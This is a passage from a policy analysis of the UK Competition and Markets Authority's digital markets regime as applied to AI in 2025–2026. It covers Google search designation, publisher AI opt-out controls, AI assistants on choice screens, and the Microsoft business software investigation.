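These steps are useful, but they do not put the CMA on equal terms with the firms it regulates. A designated firm can afford to contest every detail, and the CMA gets much of what it knows about the firm's products from the firm itself. Staff may also move between the two. Hayter said the CMA received a good number of approaches from people at the very biggest technology firms when it was recruiting. Cardell expected the people who worked on the regime in its first year to be "gold dust" to other employers. Officials who hope to work for a company later may be reluctant to antagonise it, though neither Hayter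 nor Cardell connected staff moves with capture.

Baroness Wheatcroft doubted that "asking nicely, persuading and negotiating" would work on companies that had used every trick to avoid full compliance in the EU. Hayter replied that there was a "hard backstop" of substantial fines, and cited the saying about speaking softly and carrying a big stick. The 2024 Act does provide this backstop. The CMA can fine a firm for breaking a conduct requirement, and can fine it up to 5% of its daily worldwide turnover for each day it fails to comply with an enforcement order. It can also fine a senior manager who fails, without a reasonable excuse, to prevent certain breaches of an information request. Anyone who deliberately destroys information the CMA has demanded can go to prison for up to two years.

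Wheatcroft then asked whether he had a date for losing patience, and he preferred not to set one. Cardell added that if several firms had SMS in the same activity, the CMA might treat them differently depending on how each behaved. This gives a firm some reason to cooperate, but a firm that profits from the current situation also gains from long negotiations. Without a deadline, outsiders can't easily tell when the CMA has let talks run on too long.

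Wheatcroft also asked what the CMA would do if companies kept new products out of the UK, as some had in the EU. Hayter recalled that Apple had blamed regulatory uncertainty, and singled out the EU's interoperability requirement, when it described its plans for Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. Meta had complained more broadly about uncertainty when it discussed its AI products. Hayter could not see "any scenario" in which the UK would adopt a rule like the EU's, because the CMA would discuss any requirement at length with the firm and others before imposing it.

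That was a strong assurance to give in the regime's first week. Consultation can make a rule clearer, but a company may still withhold a product because it dislikes what the rule requires. The Act allows the CMA to impose interoperability requirements, and a company can bargain over a proposed requirement by threatening to delay a launch. Hayter did not say how the CMA would respond to such a threat.

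When pressed to put a figure on the harm to the UK, Hayter could offer only old estimates from the CMA's study of digital advertising. The CMA had used data from 2018 and 2019 to estimate that digital advertising cost about £500 per household and that excess profits were £2.4 billion. He was more worried about the harm from products that never reached the market, which is very difficult to measure.

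Lord Hall reminded Hayter that the committee had recently recommended an urgent investigation into whether technology firms were using their dominance to obtain data for training AI. Hayter said publishers had raised concerns about the connection between search indexing and scraping, the automated copying of their pages. A news site needs search engines to index its articles so readers can find them. If a search company also uses those articles to train a model or support its AI answers, the publisher may feel unable to refuse.

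Hayter said the CMA had discussed this with publishers but had not recently gathered formal evidence, and would do so if one of the first investigations covered the subject. The CMA later took up the matter in its work on Google's search business. Hayter also cautioned that action on competition was unlikely to be the whole solution for the news industry, given its wider problems.

### The case against an AI competition law

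Near the end of the session, Lord Knight said an anti-competitive outcome seemed inevitable because generative AI needs so much energy and computing power that only a few wealthy, established companies can develop it. Cardell answered that the CMA's job was to prevent that outcome. For example, it could use conduct requirements to keep a smaller developer free to leave a large partner for another.

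Knight then asked whether the UK needed legislation specifically on AI. Hayter said it did not need any for market power, because the 2024 Act "does not contain the words AI or indeed any other technology". The Act uses broad economic concepts, which cover market power in AI markets as well as power that AI helps a firm to gain elsewhere. He limited his answer to the CMA's own field and noted that the government was considering a separate law on the most critical safety risks.

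The CMA's later work supports Hayter on the breadth of the wording. The CMA needed no new statute to propose designating Microsoft in business software (*Proposed decision*, 2026). Consumer law reaches further, because it applies to businesses of any size without a finding of market power. When Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK on 24 November 2026, the CMA (2026) explained that the same consumer rules apply to it as to any other product. Meta must describe it clearly, leave out nothing important and offer fair terms. A law that Parliament had written in 2023 around the AI products of the day would probably have focused on chatbots, and might have fitted agents badly. But if the CMA suspected that Muse was misleading people, it could not use its consumer powers to order Meta to run a test.

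The Act is weaker while market power is still forming. A firm can be designated only if its power is entrenched as well as substantial, so a developer that is winning the market with a new product may not qualify until customers and rivals have come to depend on it. The nine-month investigation would start only then. Until then, the CMA has its voluntary principles, merger control and ordinary competition law, but Hayter had told MPs that ordinary competition law was not very effective in fast-moving markets.

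A statute about AI would not by itself fix this. Parliament would have to decide which developers to bind before anyone knew which of them would become powerful, and if it bound them all, it would create the burden on small firms that Hayter had warned about. Parliament could instead lower the threshold, without mentioning AI, so that the CMA could set rules for a firm whose power is substantial but not yet entrenched. The CMA would then sometimes restrict a firm whose lead was about to disappear anyway. Nobody on the committee asked Hayter whether a lower threshold would be worth that risk.

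## The digital markets regime applied to AI, 2025 and 2026

By June 2026 the CMA had opened four SMS investigations, covering Google's search engine, Apple's and Google's mobile platforms, and Microsoft's business software. None was about AI models or chatbots as such. The CMA dealt with AI as the companies built it into these older products.

Besides his managerial role in the search case, Hayter shared formal responsibility for its decisions. The CMA's case page, *Google's general search and search advertising services*, lists him as one of five decision makers, alongside Cardell, two non-executive directors and a panel member.

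### Google search

The CMA opened the search investigation on 14 January 2025, a week after Hayter's evidence to the Lords. On 10 October it designated Google in general search and search advertising. Hayter said that day more than 90% of UK searches took place on Google. The designation was not a finding of wrongdoing.

The CMA had to decide how much of Google's AI counted as search. It included AI Overviews (the summaries Google's models write above the ordinary links) and AI Mode (which lets people search by conversation). It left out Gemini, Google's separate AI assistant, but said it would keep this under review because it was unsure how the market would develop. It could add Gemini later, after a consultation, if "certain factors" changed.

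Google (2025) had agreed in July that the designation should include AI Overviews and AI Mode but not Gemini. But it complained that the CMA meant to reassess Gemini on "unknown and unknowable criteria". The complaint is reasonable, because a company can't plan around an unwritten test. However, people can put the same question to AI Mode or Gemini, and any boundary the CMA fixed in 2025 might make little sense well before the designation expires in 2030. In June 2026 the CMA still classed Gemini as outside general search.

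### The publisher conduct requirement

The CMA's first conduct requirement addresses a problem Hayter had discussed with peers in January 2025. Publishers who need Google's search engine may feel unable to refuse to let its AI use their content. Google can train or fine-tune a model on the pages it copies for search. It can also use them for "grounding", in which the system retrieves a page when someone asks a question and bases its answer on that page.

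The CMA proposed the requirement on 28 January 2026 and imposed it on 3 June. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) requires Google to let publishers keep content it has collected for search out of AI Overviews, AI Mode and its AI services outside search. "Publisher" here means anyone who puts content on the web, so it covers shops and travel sites as well as newspapers. Google must not rank a publisher lower in ordinary search results, in the UK or abroad, for withholding content. It also can't pay another company to copy the withheld pages.

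The requirement therefore covers Gemini, even though Gemini is outside the designation. The 2024 Act lets the CMA stop a designated firm from requiring or encouraging people to use its other products alongside the designated one. The CMA applied this power to publishers, whose pages Google had been using for both search and AI.

Google must also tell publishers how it uses their content and how people engage with it in AI answers. It has to take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, with a clear way to reach the original page.

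The CMA made one important change to its proposal in response to publishers, extending the controls to the fine-tuning of the models behind AI answers in search. The January version had not covered fine-tuning, and many publishers warned that Google could use it to get round an opt-out. Google objected that a control on fine-tuning might make its ranking of the withheld pages less accurate, but the CMA thought Google could reduce that risk. Google does not have to remove anything its models learned before a publisher opted out.

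Publishers lost several other arguments:

- Google need not offer separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode, so a publisher can't leave one and stay in the other.
- Google may still use withheld content that it finds in open-source datasets, which the CMA reasoned are available to everyone. Publishers replied that the legality of some of these datasets is in doubt.
- Google need not set up a complaints process for wrongly credited content. Its index covers billions of websites, and the CMA thought such a process would be too onerous.
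- Google need not publish figures on how accurate its answers are. The CMA had seen no evidence that they were less accurate than those of comparable services, and did not want to put Google alone at a disadvantage.

Google resisted controls for individual pages, arguing that they would force it to copy sites repeatedly, which would burden both it and the sites. It later accepted that the controls were feasible. The CMA had seen no evidence of the extra copying and insisted on the controls. They could matter a good deal to a newspaper, which might keep its investigations out of AI answers but leave its recipes in.

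#### Refusal and payment

The CMA hopes that publishers who can refuse will be able to negotiate payment. Some publishers doubted this because AI Overviews are so prominent that they might not dare to opt out. Also, if one news site withdraws, Google can usually answer the question from another, and the site that withdrew loses any visits the AI answer would have sent it. Refusing helps most when a publisher has material that nobody else has, or when many publishers refuse at once.

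Some respondents wanted the CMA to move straight to fair terms, including payment. Hayter had set out a slower plan in a January blog post for the CMA, *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026). The CMA would wait 12 months to see what the first measures achieved before deciding whether to act on terms. In May, Google announced that it would build more AI into search, including agents. The CMA imposed the requirement a fortnight later and said it would bring its work on terms forward "if needed", but it has not said what would count as need.

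Google objected that the requirement was unfair because it could restrict Google more heavily than its close AI rivals. That is true, and it follows from the design of the regime. OpenAI does not run a search engine that publishers can't realistically leave. The CMA would find the difference in treatment harder to justify if Google's AI rivals became just as hard for publishers to refuse.

#### Enforcement

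Most of the requirement came into force on 3 December 2026, six months after the CMA imposed it. Google has until 3 March 2027 to provide the page-level controls. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google plans to offer its controls worldwide, although the CMA's rule covers only answers shown to people in the UK.

Google must report to the CMA every six months for the first year, and then annually if the CMA is generally satisfied. The reports must include data on how much publishers use each control. Several publishers wanted an independent audit at the outset, which Google called inefficient and disproportionate. The CMA decided against one, but it can commission an expert report later, and can investigate and fine Google for a breach.

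The CMA will therefore start with Google's own account of what it has done, which the CMA can check using its testing power under the 2024 Act. If a publisher suspected that Google was ignoring the publisher's refusal, the CMA could order Google to run suitable queries and hand over the results.

Two further requirements followed on 17 June. The first obliges Google to rank ordinary results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, and the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) extends this to Google's AI features in search. Google must also give businesses notice of significant changes and a way to raise concerns. The second makes it easier for people to take their Google search data to other companies. Data portability was the one measure Hayter had recommended to peers in 2017.

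### AI assistants on choice screens

A choice screen is a menu that asks people to pick their default search service. In June 2025 the CMA (2025) said a legal duty to show one was among its early priorities, and that the options might include AI assistants. When Hayter spoke in September 2026, the CMA had not decided whether to include them, and he described both sides without choosing between them. Some respondents wanted assistants on the screen because people now look for information that way, while others thought assistants do not deliver what people expect of a search engine.

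On 23 September, the CMA (2026) concluded that Google's choice screens should include AI assistants. Google would have to show the screen when someone first uses an Android phone or opens Chrome, and prompt them to choose again every year. An assistant could appear if it met technical, security and other criteria. Any service on the screen would have to credit publishers fairly, which would extend a version of Google's new duty to companies that the CMA has not designated. Cardell said people were increasingly using assistants as their search service, but Google's choice screens did not include them.

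*Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the screen would have 12 places and that people using Chrome on a computer or an iPhone could not skip it. Google contested the inclusion of assistants, while OpenAI wanted wider eligibility, according to EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026). The search company DuckDuckGo worried that the method for allocating places could favour large AI apps. If so, a measure intended to help Google's rivals might help OpenAI more than it helps the small search engines that have competed with Google for years.

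The proposal also weakens the case for the decision to leave Gemini out of the designation, because if people use ChatGPT as a search service, they can use Gemini as one too. But Google can also argue that assistants are real competition and that its share of conventional searches overstates its power.

A choice screen may not change much. KGI (2026), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, told the CMA that there is broad agreement in the research on Europe that choice screens alone have failed to alter the market. Many people will probably pick the name they know. A yearly prompt may help a little by giving newer services more than one chance. It may also help that ChatGPT is far better known than the search engines on earlier European screens.

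The CMA published the responses on 26 October. *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* (Wraight, 2026) reported on 5 November that the CMA was still analysing them. It expects to decide by the end of the year.

### Microsoft's business software

In March 2026 the CMA's board decided to investigate Microsoft's business software, and the investigation opened in May. The CMA's *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* lists the products under investigation, including office software, operating systems for computers and servers, database systems and security software. The CMA would look at whether Microsoft makes it harder for customers to switch by bundling products, limiting how well rival products work with its own, or using default settings.

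AI is a major reason for the case. Digital Watch's *CMA opens Strategic Market Status investigation into Microsoft business software* notes that the CMA would examine how well competing AI services can integrate with Microsoft's software. An AI assistant is much more useful at work if it can read the company's documents, emails and calendars. Microsoft's Copilot is already built into the programs where many businesses keep them, while a rival needs Microsoft's cooperation to get the same access. If Microsoft withheld that access, or bundled Copilot so that customers had little reason to pay for another assistant, a better product could lose to Copilot. Hayter said in September that the CMA wanted customers to be able to "mix and match" AI services from competing suppliers.

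There are reasonable arguments against this concern. The CMA has accepted that integration has benefits, businesses can buy assistants directly from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and some of the most valuable uses, such as writing software, do not depend much on Microsoft Office. The concern is strongest for routine office work, where the assistant needs the customer's own files.

On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft in this "business software ecosystem" and published an indicative roadmap of possible measures. The consultation has closed, and the CMA must decide by 13 February 2027. A designation would not immediately change anything for rival assistants. Google's first conduct requirement took effect nearly 14 months after its designation. At the same pace, a rule on Microsoft would take effect in about April 2028.

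The investigation also covers a concern from the CMA's earlier cloud market investigation, that Microsoft's software licensing terms discourage customers from using other companies' clouds. AI developers who rent computing power have a direct interest in the cloud market. The CMA chose a voluntary process for other cloud problems. In March 2026 it announced that Microsoft and Amazon were taking steps on interoperability and on egress fees, the charges for moving data out of a cloud. By October it thought they could do more, according to its *Business software and cloud services*, and in November it asked cloud developers for further evidence. Hayter has said that a formal SMS investigation into cloud remains possible, depending on what the two firms do.

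### Hayter's defence of the CMA's approach

Hayter gave his fullest public defence of this record in September 2026, at an event held by the News Media Association and the campaign group Reset. *Bottleneck Britain*, a report just published by the think tank the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), had called for bolder enforcement and a new government steer to the CMA. Hayter welcomed much of its analysis and picked out a poll in which companies were more worried by the market power of large platforms than by access to finance or talent. But he rejected the suggestion that the CMA had lost its way, and compared it to the runner Josh Kerr, who announced months ahead that he would break the mile record and then did.

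He organised the defence around impact, flexibility, proportionality and participation. Impact meant benefits to people in the UK as workers, shareholders and consumers. He said proportionality "doesn't mean being timid", but that the CMA should intervene only where the benefits outweigh the costs. He also repeated his assurance to the Lords that participation did not mean cosiness.

The argument about flexibility was mainly about commitments. The CMA designated Apple and Google in mobile platforms in October 2025, and in February 2026 it secured commitments from them that took effect on 1 April. According to Steptoe's *The tiger awakes*, both companies agreed to be more open about how they review and rank apps and use developers' data, and Apple agreed to set up a process for developers to request access to features of its iPhone and iPad software. That process could matter to the maker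 of an AI assistant, which may need such access to compete with Apple's own, but it does not guarantee that Apple will agree.

Hayter said commitments were the best route early in the regime, for issues that were well understood and fairly easy to address. He expected later issues to be trickier and told the audience not to assume that the CMA would accept commitments everywhere. He added that commitments "are only as good as the monitoring and enforcement of them". Developers had begun to use Apple's process by then, but the first compliance data was not due until the end of the month, so it was too early to call the approach a success. The firms made these commitments before any investigation for a breach, so if one of them broke a commitment, the CMA would probably have to impose a conduct requirement before it could issue a fine.

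Hayter also connected competition to **digital sovereignty**, a country's ability to control the technology it depends on. He said the two overlap in cloud services and, increasingly, in business software that includes AI. When customers are locked into one supplier, they face higher prices, and the country depends on that supplier for essential services. More competition would widen the choice of suppliers and make the UK more resilient.

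This is a good argument against depending on a single company, but it does less to address dependence on the United States. The main alternatives to Microsoft's cloud are Amazon's and Google's, and most of the leading rivals to Copilot are also American. A competition authority can't create a British or European challenger, though it can keep the market open to one.

#### The steer and the pace

The government's strategic steer sets out the policy aims the CMA should take into account. Hayter quoted the request in it that the CMA be "swift, predictable, independent and proportionate", and thought it hard to want a competition authority to act otherwise. He left ministers to decide whether to issue a new steer. In response to the IPPR, the government said it backed the CMA to use its tools as robustly as the CMA considered necessary.

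The government's steer matters when the CMA chooses what to leave alone, even though few people would object to its wording. In a January 2026 blog post, Hayter listed it among the things that would guide future decisions on Google search. Ministers had also intervened more directly. In January 2025, a week after the search investigation opened, they replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with an interim chair, Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business. They wanted regulators to do more for economic growth. The replacement gave officials a reason to consider how ministers would receive a bold decision, but it does not show that the CMA went easier on anyone. The CMA has since designated Google twice and Apple once.

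Hayter's claim that the CMA has done what it said it would do is largely accurate. The CMA published its plans for search and mobile in the summer of 2025 and has mostly followed them. But it wrote those plans itself, and following a slow plan does not answer the complaint that the CMA is slow. It made the choice screen an early priority in June 2025 but had still not decided on it 17 months later. Publishers waited almost 23 months from the start of the search investigation for the first controls the CMA could enforce, and Google redesigned its search engine in the meantime.

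The CMA spent much of that time on steps that the 2024 Act requires, which even a bolder regulator could not have skipped. But it could have consulted on the first conduct requirements during the designation inquiry, as Cardell told peers in January 2025 it intended to do. Instead it published a roadmap in June 2025 and began consulting in January 2026, more than three months after the designation. Consulting during the inquiry might have given publishers their controls several months sooner.
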